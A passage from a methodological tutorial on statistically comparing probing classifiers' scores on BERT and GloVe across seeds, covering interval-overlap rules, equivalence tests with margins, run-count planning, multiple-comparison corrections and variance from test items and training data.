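The difference is significant at the 0.05 level, as in Welch's test, but not at the 0.01 level. With few runs, the permutation test cannot produce very small p-values. With five runs per probe, the smallest possible p-value is 2/252 = 0.008, which occurs when every score of one probe is above every score of the other. With three runs per probe, it is 2/20 = 0.1, so no result can be significant at the 0.05 level, because three runs provide little evidence without assumptions about the distribution.

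With fifty runs per probe, the scores can be divided into two groups of fifty in about 10²⁹ ways, too many to list. A program instead shuffles the labels at random, say 100,000 times, and estimates the p-value from those shuffles, counting the actual grouping as one of them. But the test requires every run's score, so readers can't do it from a table of means and half-widths.

Shuffling tests whether the two sets of scores come from the same distribution, not only whether they have the same mean. If one probe's scores vary much more than the other's, and especially if the numbers of runs also differ, using the difference in means as the statistic can give misleading p-values. Using Welch's t instead in steps 1 and 3 largely corrects this.

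Runs that share a random split need a paired version of either test. The researcher subtracts one probe's score from the other's within each split, then analyses the differences with a one-sample t-test or by flipping their signs at random. Five pairs allow only 2⁵ = 32 patterns of signs, so the sign-flipping test cannot give a p-value below 2/32 ≈ 0.06. Treating paired runs as independent usually loses precision, because shared splits tend to make both scores high or low together.

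### Intervals designed for comparison by eye

Authors can keep the overlap rule by changing the confidence level of the plotted intervals so that two intervals overlap exactly when their difference is not significant. For equal standard errors, the intervals have to shrink by a factor of √2. For a test at 0.05, z drops from 1.96 to 1.39, which gives an 83.4 percent interval. For a test at 0.01, it drops from 2.58 to 1.82, which gives a 93.1 percent interval. BERT's half-widths for tense would shrink by about 30 percent, and the two intervals would no longer overlap.

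Payton, Greenstone and Schenker (2003) studied how to use overlap when no standard test exists, with the comparison of effective doses as an example. MacGregor-Fors and Payton (2013), in *Contrasting Diversity Values*, later checked the adjusted levels for asymmetric intervals, which ecologists often get when they estimate animal densities. They simulated 48 log-normal distributions, which have a long right tail. For each distribution, they drew two samples from the same population 10,000 times and counted how often the intervals overlapped at each whole-percentage confidence level. They recommend intervals of 76, 84 and 94 percent to match tests at 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01, respectively.

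The recommended levels are the theoretical levels for normal data (75.5, 83.4 and 93.1 percent), each rounded up. Rounding down would push the error rate slightly above the target. For example, 93 percent intervals give an error rate of 0.0104, and 94 percent intervals give 0.0078 (own calculation). These two levels are hard to distinguish in the simulations. In the one set of results that MacGregor-Fors and Payton print in full, the intervals overlapped in 98.99 percent of cases at 93 percent confidence and in 98.98 percent at 94 percent.

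The adjusted confidence levels depend on the ratio of the standard errors. According to Maghsoodloo and Huang, matching a test at 0.05 requires 85.6 percent intervals if one standard error is twice the other and 90.4 percent intervals if it is five times as large. With more than two means, a single level is therefore usually a compromise. Wright and colleagues explain a method that chooses the level so that the average error rate over all pairs matches the intended rate. For commuting times in Arizona, Colorado and Wyoming, 79 percent intervals give an average error rate of about 0.10, but the rates for the three pairs are 0.080, 0.107 and 0.119.

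Armstrong and Poirier instead start by running the proper test for every pair, using whatever method suits the data. A program then tries many confidence levels to find those at which interval overlap agrees with the tests most often. If several levels do equally well, Armstrong and Poirier can pick one in the middle, where both the overlaps and the gaps are easy to see. The tests determine which differences are significant, and the plot only displays the results.

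They apply this to an experiment in which Americans chose between two high school students for a scholarship. The students differed in party and sometimes in grades. The published plot has three panels of five estimates each, which makes 30 within-panel pairs. With 95 percent intervals, checking for overlap gives the wrong answer about significance for seven of the 30 pairs. With intervals at any confidence level from 81.7 to 86.3 percent, the check is right for all 30.

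Sometimes no confidence level represents every test correctly. In another of their examples, the best level for 78 tests was 76.6 percent. Intervals at that level misrepresented five of the tests, while 95 percent intervals misrepresented 21. Their program flags such cases so that researchers can mention them in the text.

The method works for BERT's results on coordination inversion, where the six conditions make 15 pairs. The published 99 percent intervals misrepresent two of these pairs, the norm-only score with random vectors and the norm-only score with random predictions. Any confidence level between about 90 and 97 percent would represent all 15 correctly (own calculation).

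Cumming objects to unusual confidence levels because readers are likely to take any error bar for a 95 percent interval and overestimate how precise each mean is. Wright and colleagues raise the same concern and suggest two-tiered error bars, in which the inner section shows the interval for comparisons and the full bar shows the usual interval. That works in a plot, but a results table would need another column.

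Cumming prefers to keep the usual intervals and learn how much they can overlap when a difference is significant. When the overlap is half the average length of an arm, the p-value is about 0.05 for 95 percent intervals and about 0.01 for 99 percent intervals. This rule is slightly cautious, because the exact threshold for large samples and equal arms is 0.59 of an arm. It requires independent means, at least ten measurements in each group, and arms that differ in length by no more than a factor of two.

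BERT's tense intervals meet these conditions. They overlap by 0.0003, which is 0.3 of their average arm of 0.0010, and the difference is significant at 0.01. For coordination inversion, the overlap is 0.25 of an arm with random vectors and 0.79 with fully destroyed vectors, which again agrees with the direct tests (own calculations).

### The case for the overlap rule

The overlap rule requires no further calculation, so a reader can apply it to any pair of rows in a table, including pairs the authors didn't compare. It also sets the same stated criterion for every comparison in a study, which leaves authors less room to choose a convenient test afterwards.

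The overlap rule is also cautious about claiming differences. When the interval for each mean is valid, separated intervals are strong evidence that the means differ. If Klubička and Kelleher had used direct tests, they would have had more significant differences to explain, some too small to matter. The rule's low effective significance level also offers some protection against false positives when a study makes many comparisons.

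*Short- and medium-term cost effects of non-indicated thyroid diagnostics*, a study of German health insurance claims, uses the overlap rule because it is easy to show and more conservative than a t-test. The study plots the average costs of two groups of patients over 20 quarters and looks for intervals that don't overlap. It notes that a t-test may find a difference where the intervals overlap, and it reports the t-tests in an appendix. Probing studies could do the same with almost no extra work, since the runs already exist.

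The overlap rule misses many real differences when used alone. Maghsoodloo and Huang give an example with nine measurements per group and a true difference of 0.8 standard deviations. A t-test at 0.05 would detect it 36 percent of the time, and the overlap rule about 10 percent of the time. With 99 percent intervals and many runs, if a direct test would detect a difference 80 percent of the time, the overlap rule would detect it only 41 percent of the time. The rule would need about 1.7 times as many runs to reach 80 percent, or 86 per probe instead of 50 (own calculations for equal standard errors).

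The overlap rule is also unevenly strict, because its effective significance level changes with the ratio of the two standard errors. A researcher who reports 99 percent intervals hasn't chosen to test at 0.00027. Someone who wants a stricter level than 0.01 can test the difference directly at 0.001, which applies the same standard to every pair.

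## What it takes to conclude that two probes score the same

Under the overlap rule, destroying BERT's norm has no significant effect on the probe's score in seven of the ten tasks. The published figures support concluding that the score stays the same, meaning within 0.002 AUC, in only two of those seven. A direct test shows a difference for tense. For the other four, the results are compatible both with no difference and with a difference larger than 0.002 (own calculations).

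### A nonsignificant result can be a missed difference

A test may find no significant difference between two probes because their mean scores are equal or because the study has too little power. Suppose the true means differ by 0.002 and each probe's scores have a standard deviation of 0.006 across seeds, about the spread of the random baselines on two-class tasks. With 50 runs per probe, a direct test at the 0.01 level would detect the difference about 17 percent of the time, and the overlap rule with 99 percent intervals would detect it about 2 percent of the time (own calculations).

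Greenland and colleagues argue that a large p-value is not evidence for the null hypothesis. Several nonsignificant results can together be good evidence against it. In their example, five studies that each have a p-value of 0.10 give a combined p-value of 0.01.

*A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* says that many authors wrongly report "no effect" when the p-value is above 0.05 or an interval includes zero. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, almost all of which based that conclusion on a nonsignificant test.

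A nonsignificant result doesn't show that two probes score the same, even if the test has high power. Suppose a test at the 0.05 level has 90 percent power to detect a certain difference, which means that the difference is 3.24 standard errors. If the observed difference is 1.8 standard errors, the p-value for no difference is 0.07, which is not significant. But the p-value for a true difference of 3.24 standard errors is 0.15, so the data fit that difference better than they fit equality (own calculation, following a point by Greenland and colleagues).

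With few seeds, a study can at most rule out large differences. *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* (2026) trains each model with three seeds and acknowledges this limit. With three runs per model, a t-test at the 0.05 level reaches 80 percent power only if the true difference is at least about three times the standard deviation across seeds (own calculation).

### Equal means and equal distributions

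Klubička and Kelleher use "might" in their overlap rule, but in the captions of their results tables they state that scores with overlapping intervals do belong to the same distribution. This is a much stronger claim than saying that the means are equal, because two probes can have the same average score while one varies more from seed to seed.

For bigram shift in BERT, for example, the intervals for the original vectors (0.9382 ±0.0006) and for those with random norms (0.9371 ±0.0010) overlap, so the table marks the two scores as sharing a distribution. The half-widths imply seed standard deviations of 0.0016 and 0.0026. If both conditions had 50 runs and normally distributed scores, a difference in spread that large would be very unlikely by chance (p below 0.01 even after allowing for rounding; own calculation). The two distributions therefore probably differ, even if their means are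 equal.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares whole distributions. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, advise against it for comparing algorithms because it can't show which one is better. It also can't establish that two distributions are the same, because it can miss a difference when there are few runs.

Klubička and Kelleher ask about average scores, so the distributions don't have to match. Whether they match matters more to someone who will train a probe once and use it, especially if a few seeds fail badly. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, warn that five runs often include no such failure, so two methods can look equivalent when one of them fails more often.

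### Testing whether a difference is small enough

*Making 'null effects' informative* points out that no statistical test can show that a difference is exactly zero. An equivalence test can show that the difference is smaller than a stated margin. The method comes from drug research, where a manufacturer has to show that a generic drug reaches the bloodstream in nearly the same amount as the original. The null hypothesis is that the means differ by at least the margin, rather than the usual one that they are equal, so the researcher needs evidence to conclude that the difference is smaller.

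1. Before seeing the results, choose a margin, the smallest difference that would matter.
2. Calculate the difference between the two means and its confidence interval.
3. If the whole interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin, conclude that the difference is smaller than the margin.

The standard equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests. One has to reject a difference at or below the lower limit, and the other has to reject a difference at or above the upper limit. The true difference can't be beyond both limits at once, so each test can use the full significance level. An equivalence test at 0.05 therefore corresponds to a 90 percent interval, and one at 0.01 to a 98 percent interval. The 99 percent intervals below are slightly stricter than a test at 0.01.

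This example uses an illustrative margin of 0.002 AUC, since Klubička and Kelleher set no margin and a real one must be chosen before the results are known.

For subject number, the probe scores 0.9074 ±0.0008 on BERT's original vectors and 0.9078 ±0.0008 on those with random norms. The difference is 0.0004 ±0.0011, which gives an interval from −0.0007 to 0.0015. The whole interval lies within the margin, so the data support the conclusion that the two scores are nearly equal.

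For coordination inversion, the scores are 0.7472 ±0.0016 and 0.7492 ±0.0018. The difference is 0.0020 ±0.0024, which gives an interval from −0.0004 to 0.0044. This interval includes zero, so the difference is not significant at 0.01, but it also extends well past 0.002, so the result is inconclusive. Under the overlap rule, the two tasks look alike because the intervals for the two scores overlap in both tasks.

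Lakens distinguishes four possible outcomes when a researcher runs both kinds of test, and all four occur in BERT's results (own calculations):

| Task | Change in AUC when the norm is destroyed | 99 percent interval | Outcome with a margin of 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | −0.0003 | −0.0017 to 0.0011 | Near-equal |
| Subject number | +0.0004 | −0.0007 to 0.0015 | Near-equal |
| Top constituents | −0.0015 | −0.0019 to −0.0011 | Different, but within the margin |
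| Word content | −0.0037 | −0.0041 to −0.0033 | Different |
| Tree depth | −0.0042 | −0.0065 to −0.0019 | Different |
| Tense | −0.0017 | −0.0031 to −0.0003 | Different |
| Object number | −0.0016 | −0.0041 to 0.0009 | Inconclusive |
| Coordination inversion | +0.0020 | −0.0004 to 0.0044 | Inconclusive |
| Bigram shift | −0.0011 | −0.0023 to 0.0001 | Inconclusive |
| Odd man out | −0.0005 | −0.0026 to 0.0016 | Inconclusive |

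The Top constituents result shows that a difference can be significant and still too small to matter. But that difference is only narrowly within the margin, and rounding in the published figures could put it outside. Knopov and Shvai report a clearer case, in which two learning rates for fine-tuning BERT gave accuracies on a language task that differed by 0.0040, with a 90 percent interval from 0.0028 to 0.0052. The whole interval is above zero and below their margin of 0.01.

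More runs might settle the inconclusive tasks. If destroying the norm truly made no difference to coordination inversion, about 130 runs per condition would give an 80 percent chance of showing near-equality at 0.01 (own calculation). If the true difference is 0.002 or more, more runs will only make it clearer that the scores are not near-equal.

### How to justify a margin

Whether two scores count as the same depends on the margin, so the conclusion is arbitrary if the margin is. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares ways of routing text through a language model. 5 of 10 pairs count as equivalent with a margin of 0.02 in the model's loss, and all 10 do with a margin of 0.03.

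The best basis for the margin is a decision that the difference in scores would affect. In research on back pain, for example, a common margin is 9 mm on a 100 mm pain scale, because patients begin to report feeling slightly better at that difference. Knopov and Shvai chose 0.01 AUC for comparing two training methods because they judged that a smaller gain would not justify the new method's extra complexity. For a probe that someone will deploy, the margin is the most AUC they could lose by switching to a probe that needs less compute and still be making the better choice.

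Klubička and Kelleher's question involves no such decision, but the side effect of their noise can also help set a margin. In GloVe, destroying the norm lowers the score for subject number by 0.0056, although a probe given only the norm scores at chance on that task (0.5003). If noise alone can lower a score that much, a drop of 0.002 is little evidence that the norm matters, and a margin of about 0.005 would be easier to defend for GloVe. BERT would need its own estimate, since randomizing the norm lowers its scores less on most tasks.

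Researchers can also base the margin on a larger effect that they already consider important. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a margin of 5 percentage points for comparisons within a group of eight language models, because the gap between that group and a separate high-fidelity group is 30 to 48 points. It also reports results for margins of 3 and 7 points to show how much the results depend on the margin.

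*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) uses an equivalence test to compare linear probes with small neural networks on ten models, with a margin of 0.03 in a partial correlation. This margin is twice the tolerance it uses for treating the best three layers as about equally good, so differences between probe types are judged on the same scale as differences between layers.

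Some researchers set the equivalence margin at the seed standard deviation. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) uses roughly that level, 3 to 4 percentage points, on the grounds that a smaller difference can't be distinguished from variation between runs. That holds for single runs, but averages over many runs can reveal much smaller differences. A difference of one seed standard deviation also isn't negligible, since the better probe would score higher in 76 percent of comparisons between single runs if scores are normally distributed (own calculation). Perversely, the rule also makes it easier for a less stable probe to pass as equivalent to another, because a larger standard deviation widens the margin.

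When there is no other basis for choosing the margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest difference that the study has the resources to detect. With 50 runs per probe and a seed standard deviation of 0.006, an equivalence test at the 0.01 level has 80 percent power for a margin of about 0.0043 (own calculation). Because this margin reflects the study's resources, readers who care about smaller differences can ignore a finding of equivalence.

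Another option is to set no margin and report the narrowest one the data support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this for AUC scores near chance, so that its conclusions don't depend on a chosen threshold. For the BERT results, the narrowest margins at 0.01 are 0.0014 for subject number and 0.0041 for coordination inversion (own calculation). *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures exclusion bounds. They rule out larger differences but don't establish equivalence, because nobody said beforehand that a difference of that size would be unimportant. For published tables without a margin, an exclusion bound is probably the most honest summary.

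Equivalence tests still reduce a continuous result to a yes-or-no verdict. The editorial in *Ecology and Evolution* objects to such verdicts in general and asks authors to report effect sizes with their errors. Reporting the interval for the difference alongside the margin meets most of that objection, because readers can then apply their own margin. Knopov and Shvai recommend this format.

### How many runs a comparison needs

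For a direct test of two means with the same seed standard deviation s, the number of runs per probe is approximately

n = 2s²(z₁ + z₂)²/d²

where d is the true difference to detect. The value of z₁ depends on the significance level (2.576 for a two-sided test at 0.01) and z₂ on the power (0.842 for 80 percent). With s = 0.006 and d = 0.002, this gives 2 × 9 × 3.418², or about 210 runs per probe.

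The overlap rule requires a gap √2 times as large, so z₁ must also be multiplied by √2. This gives about 362 runs.

The formula for an equivalence test is similar, with the margin in place of d. If the true difference is zero, z₁ is 2.326 for a test at 0.01 and z₂ is 1.282 for 80 percent power. z₂ is higher than before because the estimate can be either too high or too low to pass the test.

| Aim, with a seed standard deviation of 0.006 and 80 percent power | Runs per probe (own calculations) |
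|---|---|
| Detect a difference of 0.002 with a direct test at 0.01 | 210 |
| Detect a difference of 0.002 with the overlap rule and 99 percent intervals | 362 |
| Show that the difference is below 0.002 at 0.01, if it is really zero | 235 |
| Show that the difference is below 0.002 at 0.01, if it is really 0.001 | 723 |

Even a small true difference between two probes makes it much harder to show that they score nearly the same, because the true difference is then closer to the margin. Assuming a true difference of exactly zero therefore gives the lowest estimate of how many runs are needed.

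The number of runs needed grows with the square of s/d, the spread of the scores divided by the difference to be detected, so it varies between comparisons in the same table. Halving the difference quadruples the number, and cutting the spread to a third reduces it to a ninth. For BERT's tense scores, with standard deviations of 0.0021 and 0.0032, about 45 runs per condition are enough to detect a difference of 0.002 (own calculation). Klubička and Kelleher's 50 runs are therefore enough for that comparison, but far too few to detect equally small differences near chance, where scores vary more.

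The formula changes when runs come in pairs that share a seed or a data split. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) trains two architectures on the same 30 seeds and calculates the number of pairs needed as (z₁ + z₂)²V/d², where V is the variance of the differences within pairs. Pairing reduces the number of runs needed only if the paired scores tend to rise and fall together. In two of Knopov and Shvai's comparisons, the paired scores moved in opposite directions, so pairing would have required more runs.

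### What studies of seed counts have found

The number of seeds needed became a prominent question in deep reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error and results vary widely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) ran one algorithm ten times with identical settings, split the runs into two sets of five, and found a significant difference between the sets (p = 0.0016).

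Colas and colleagues did something similar with a simulated running robot. They compared two groups of five seeds, both running the same algorithm, and found a significant difference (p = 0.031). To see how often this happens, they repeatedly split 42 runs of one algorithm at random into two groups. With small groups, Welch's t-test at 0.05 gave false positives slightly more than 5 percent of the time, and a bootstrap test about 10 percent. Using few seeds mainly lowers a t-test's power and doesn't by itself produce many false positives.

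Colas and colleagues also show how to choose the number of seeds. They ran two variants of an algorithm five times each and found a difference of 1,382 points in reward, which was not significant (p = 0.1). From the standard deviations, 1,341 and 990, they calculated that a test would miss a true difference of that size 51 percent of the time with five seeds and 19 percent of the time with ten. When they ran ten seeds, the difference was significant (p = 0.0037). These miss rates are for a one-sided test, and a two-sided test with ten seeds would miss the difference about 31 percent of the time (own calculation). Planning around the observed difference is also risky, because a small pilot can easily overstate the true one.

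The standard deviation estimated from a small pilot is also unreliable. In one of their examples, a true standard deviation of 1 requires 17 runs per algorithm. A pilot of five runs could plausibly yield an estimate of 0.6, and the formula would then give only seven runs. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs and more final runs than the formula gives.

Later advice on pilot size varies. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests about ten seeds. Knopov and Shvai suggest four to six per method, and they tested pilots of five using 1,000 small image classifiers that differ only in their seed. They used each pilot's variance in the formula to set the number of runs, then drew fresh runs for an equivalence test. The true difference was zero, so the test should have succeeded 80 percent of the time, but it succeeded only 60 to 66 percent of the time because two-thirds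 of the pilots led to too few runs. Replacing the pilot's variance with the upper end of an 80 percent confidence bound raised the success rate to 78 to 80 percent and increased the total number of runs by about half.

Two runs per method can establish little, as the researchers' own earlier data show. In a comparison of two training methods with two runs each, the AUCs differed by 0.0056. An equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 failed to show that the methods scored the same (p = 0.33). In a simulation based on the spread of those runs, the test succeeded only about 3 percent of the time even when the methods were equal. Reaching 80 percent would take about 12 runs per method, or about 42 if the true difference were 0.0056. These figures are rough because the spread was estimated from only four runs.

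*What Broke & Why* (2026) measured a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points between seeds when training language models with reinforcement learning. With that much variation, at a significance level of 0.05 and 80 percent power, detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds per method, a gain of 3 points takes 44, and a gain of 2 points takes about 99. Few researchers have the compute to train a large model 99 times, but probes need far less, so a pilot of 20 runs and a few hundred final runs are often realistic. These numbers cover only variation between seeds, and more runs don't reduce the uncertainty from a fixed encoder and dataset.

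### Testing many pairs

More comparisons bring more false positives. Klubička and Kelleher's six conditions form 15 pairs for each task and encoder, so ten tasks and two encoders give 300 pairs. If no true differences existed, testing each difference directly at the 0.01 level would produce three false positives on average. The overlap rule would produce about 0.08, because its effective significance level is 0.00027 when the standard errors are equal.

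Many of the 300 pairs do differ. The three conditions without any information about the sentence provide 60 pairs with no true difference. At a significance level of 0.01, direct tests should produce 0.6 false positives on average among these 60 pairs, and they produce none (own calculation).

The overlap rule thus works like a correction for multiple comparisons, but its strictness depends on the standard errors, not on the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false positive in a family of tests by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. The overlap rule with 99 percent intervals is as strict as a Bonferroni correction at 0.01 for 37 tests (own calculation), which is too strict for a single comparison and too lenient for 300.

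The Holm correction gives the same protection as Bonferroni and never finds fewer differences. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with α/m, where α is the significance level for the whole family and m is the number of tests. It compares the second smallest with α/(m − 1), the third with α/(m − 2), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017) recommends it for identifying the datasets on which one language-processing algorithm beats another.

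Consider the 20 comparisons between vectors with only the norm left and random vectors. Eight have tiny p-values. The next two, both from BERT, are about 0.0013 for coordination inversion and 0.0033 for word content, and the rest are above 0.1. The number of significant differences depends on the rule (own calculations from the rounded figures):

| Rule | Significant differences out of 20 |
|---|---|
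| Direct tests at 0.01, no correction | 10 |
| Overlap rule with 99 percent intervals | 8 |
| Bonferroni or Holm, 0.01 for the whole family | 8 |
| Bonferroni, 0.05 for the whole family | 9 |
| Holm, 0.05 for the whole family | 10 |

At a significance level of 0.05, Bonferroni compares every p-value with 0.0025, so word content fails. Holm compares word content's p-value with 0.05/11 = 0.0045, because nine differences have already passed. At 0.01, both corrections give the same results as the overlap rule, so these tests are weaker evidence that BERT's norm reflects coordination inversion than the p-value alone would suggest. The correlation between the norm and the labels is separate evidence that it does.

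Researchers also have to decide which tests to correct together as a family. Correcting for all 300 pairs would include many of little interest, such as one random baseline against another. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with random rewards, applies the Holm correction separately within seven families of 10 to 150 tests, grouped by question. Smaller families make significance easier to reach, so it is best to define them before seeing the results.

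Every correction also lowers power. With a Bonferroni correction at 0.01 for 300 pairs, detecting a difference of 0.002 in the earlier example would take about 450 runs per probe instead of 210 (own calculation). If the number of runs stays the same, more true differences will be nonsignificant, and a reader who takes nonsignificance to mean equality will be wrong more often.

Equivalence tests need their own correction when a study draws a separate conclusion about each pair, since each test is another chance to wrongly declare two probes equivalent. Knopov and Shvai note that no correction is necessary if the only claim is that all the pairs are equivalent, because every test then has to succeed.

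## Variation that an interval over probe seeds leaves out

A researcher can make a seed interval arbitrarily narrow by training more probes. For BERT's tense score of 0.9135, going from 50 runs to 5,000 would shrink the half-width from 0.0008 to about 0.00008 (own calculation). But all 5,000 runs would use the same encoder, training sentences and test sentences, so the interval still wouldn't measure how much the score would change with different ones.

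### Four parts of the variance

Suppose a researcher trains n probes on one encoder with one training set and scores them all on one test set. The variance of the mean score is then approximately

V(test items) + V(training examples) + V(encoder run) + V(seed)/n

V(test items) is the variance of the mean over other test sets of the same size and kind, and V(training examples) is its variance over other training sets for the probe. V(encoder run) is its variance over encoders retrained from scratch with the same recipe but new initial weights and a new order of the text. V(seed) is the square of the seed standard deviation, and its contribution is the only one that shrinks as n grows.

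The sum leaves out combined effects, such as one run doing unusually well on particular test sentences. Those also average out over many runs.

Some probes, such as penalised linear probes that train to convergence on fixed data, score almost the same with every seed, but their scores still vary with the choice of test items. When Yuan and Zobel resampled the test items of a sentiment task, logistic regression's accuracy of 0.90 had a standard deviation of 0.007.

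### How much the test sentences matter for BERT's tense score

In 1982 Hanley and McNeil published a formula for the standard error of an AUC that comes from a limited number of test items:

√[(A(1 − A) + (a − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (b − 1)(Q₂ − A²)) / ab]

A is the AUC, and a and b are the numbers of positive and negative items. Q₁ is the chance that two random positives both rank above the same random negative, which Hanley and McNeil approximate as A/(2 − A). Q₂ is the chance that one random positive ranks above two random negatives, which they approximate as 2A²/(1 + A).

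The terms with Q₁ and Q₂ account for pairs that share a sentence. In the tense test set, with 5,000 sentences of each class, one unusual sentence affects 5,000 pairs. If all 25 million pairs were independent, the standard error would be only 0.00006.

For an AUC of 0.9135, Q₁ is 0.8408, Q₂ is 0.8722 and A² is 0.8345. The standard error is 0.0030, ten times the 0.0003 that the seed interval implies. A 99 percent interval for the score on new sentences of the same kind would run from about 0.906 to 0.921, compared with 0.9127 to 0.9143 for the seed interval (own calculations).

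The formula is for a single probe, and averaging over runs removes some of the noise from individual sentences. But even if all the variation between seeds came from runs differing on particular sentences, the standard error of the mean would still be about 0.0021, seven times the part due to seeds (own calculation).

Adding runs therefore barely reduces the uncertainty in this kind of claim. The combined standard error from seeds and test sentences is about 0.0031 with five runs and about 0.0030 with 50 or 5,000 (own calculation). Only adding test sentences would reduce it substantially.

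### Two probes on the same test sentences

The difference between two probes' scores is more precise when both are tested on the same sentences, because a test set with many difficult sentences lowers both scores. The more strongly the two scores are correlated across possible test sets, the more of the error from the choice of test sentences cancels. For the tense scores of 0.9135 and 0.9118, separate test sets would add a standard error of about 0.0042 to the difference. A shared test set would add 0.0013 if the correlation were 0.9, and 0.0004 if it were 0.99 (own calculations).

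The gap of 0.0017 was significant at 0.01 when the test counted only variation across seeds. For it to stay significant when variation from new test sentences is included, the correlation would have to be at least 0.99 (own calculation). That is possible, because the two sets of vectors differ only in their lengths. But published means and half-widths aren't enough to calculate the correlation. Calculating it requires a paired analysis, which compares the two probes' outputs sentence by sentence.

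McNemar's test shows why the pairing matters. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, used it to compare pairs of probes on tasks that include tense. It applies to accuracy and ignores every item that both probes get right or both get wrong. If only the first probe is right on b items and only the second on c items, the test statistic is

(b − c)²/(b + c)

Take two probes that get 8,400 and 8,350 of 10,000 sentences right (invented numbers). The evidence for a difference depends on how often they disagree (own calculations):

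| Only the first probe right | Only the second probe right | Test statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 75 | 12.5 | 0.0004 |
| 1,025 | 975 | 1.25 | 0.26 |

The accuracies are the same in both rows. In the first row, the probes make nearly the same mistakes, so an advantage of 50 sentences is large compared with the few sentences on which they disagree. In the second, they disagree on a fifth of the test set, so a difference of that size is not unusual.

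McNemar's test compares two trained probes, so on its own it accounts for variation across test items but not across seeds, the opposite of a seed interval. Zhu and colleagues partly address this when they estimate power. They repeatedly draw part of the test data, run the test for each of several seeds, and count the significant results across all draws and seeds.

### Resampling seeds and test items together

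A bootstrap can cover seeds and test items at once if the researcher has saved every run's output for every test item. For the BERT comparison it would work like this:

1. Draw 50 runs with replacement from the 50 on the original vectors, and another 50 from those on the damaged vectors.
2. Draw 10,000 test sentences with replacement. Use this one draw for every run in both conditions.
3. Calculate each drawn run's AUC on the drawn sentences, average within each condition and subtract.
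4. Repeat the first three steps at least 1,000 times and read off the percentiles of the differences.

Using the same draw of sentences for both conditions preserves the pairing. If runs also come in pairs that share a random split, the first step should draw those pairs rather than individual runs.

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, extended this idea to the encoder. They trained BERT 25 times with different initial weights and a different order of the training text, and released all 25 models. Their method, the Multi-Bootstrap, draws encoders and test items with replacement and averages the scores of the drawn encoders on the drawn items. It comes in three versions:

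- In a paired comparison, each encoder appears with and without some change, and both conditions use the same draw of encoders.
- In an unpaired comparison, the two groups of encoders are unrelated, so the researcher draws from each group separately but still uses the same test items.
- In a comparison with a fixed baseline, such as one published model, only the new encoders and the test items vary. Sellam and colleagues advise caution here, because the baseline's own variance is unknown.

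When each encoder has several probe runs, the method averages them and resamples only the encoders. Probes trained on the same encoder share its peculiarities, so treating five runs on each of 25 encoders as 125 independent observations would make the interval too narrow. Sellam and colleagues prove that the method works for large samples when the score is an average over test items, such as accuracy. They expect it to work for AUC too but have not proved it.

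Their case study effectively uses probes, though it doesn't call them that. For each encoder, they trained five small classifiers on its frozen representations to decide which person a pronoun refers to. They then measured gender bias across 60 occupations as the correlation between the classifier's tendency to link an occupation with one gender and the real share of that gender in the occupation.

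They tested whether swapping pronouns in BERT's training text reduces the bias. One group of encoders received this text for the last 50,000 steps only, and the other for the whole of training. The second group had less bias, but the strength of the evidence depends on what the bootstrap resamples:

| Resampled | Difference in bias correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Encoders only | −0.070 | 0.005 |
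| Occupations only | −0.067 | 0.053 |
| Both | −0.064 | 0.132 |

The result looks clear when only the encoders are resampled. If the resampled differences are roughly normal, the p-values imply standard errors of about 0.027 for encoders, 0.041 for occupations and 0.057 for both together (own calculations, imprecise because each p-value comes from 1,000 resamples). Training more encoders would not make up for the small test set of sixty occupations.

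### New training examples and overlapping splits

Resampling saved outputs can't show how the score would change with other training examples, because finding out requires training new probes. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) modelled the whole process of comparing learning methods and found that the sampling of data, the initial weights and the choice of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) all affect results markedly. Klubička and Kelleher used default settings throughout, so hyperparameter choice adds nothing to the spread of their scores, and their results hold only for those settings.

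The simplest way to include variation from the training examples is to redraw the split of the data in every run, as Gao and colleagues do for their linear probes. The scores then vary for several reasons at once, but the usual standard error is too small because the runs are no longer independent. All the splits come from the same dataset, so any two training sets share many examples. If the dataset is unusual, the scores from every run are off in the same direction.

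Nadeau and Bengio proposed a correction for this in *Inference for the Generalization Error* (2003). For J random splits with standard deviation s, the usual variance of the mean is s²/J. They replace it with

s² × (1/J + test size/training size)

The added term comes from assuming that the correlation between two splits' scores equals the test set's share of the data. This assumption is a rule of thumb, but it captures the main point that adding more splits cannot reduce the variance below a certain level.

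Gao and colleagues used five splits, each with 64 percent of the data for training and 20 percent for testing. Their largest standard deviation on CounterFact was 1.62 points. With these figures, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.72 points for the mean, and the corrected formula gives 1.16. With 50 splits and the same standard deviation, the usual formula would give 0.23 and the corrected one 0.93 (own calculations).

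The correction matters even more for the idiom study, where each resampled split trains on 21 expressions and tests on seven. If Klubička and colleagues used 500 runs (they don't give the number), the correction would widen the interval for BERT's original vectors from ±0.0016 to about ±0.02 (own calculation). The wider margin is more believable for a claim about idioms in general. For a comparison of two probes on the same splits, s should be the standard deviation of the differences, which is usually smaller.

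With a large dataset, a cleaner option is to split the training data into separate sets. The 100,000 training sentences for tense could form ten sets of 10,000, with one group of probes trained on each. Because the sets don't overlap, the variation that training data causes in the groups' mean scores is independent from one group to the next. The spread of these means would overstate the variation for probes trained on all 100,000 sentences, because larger training sets usually give more stable probes.

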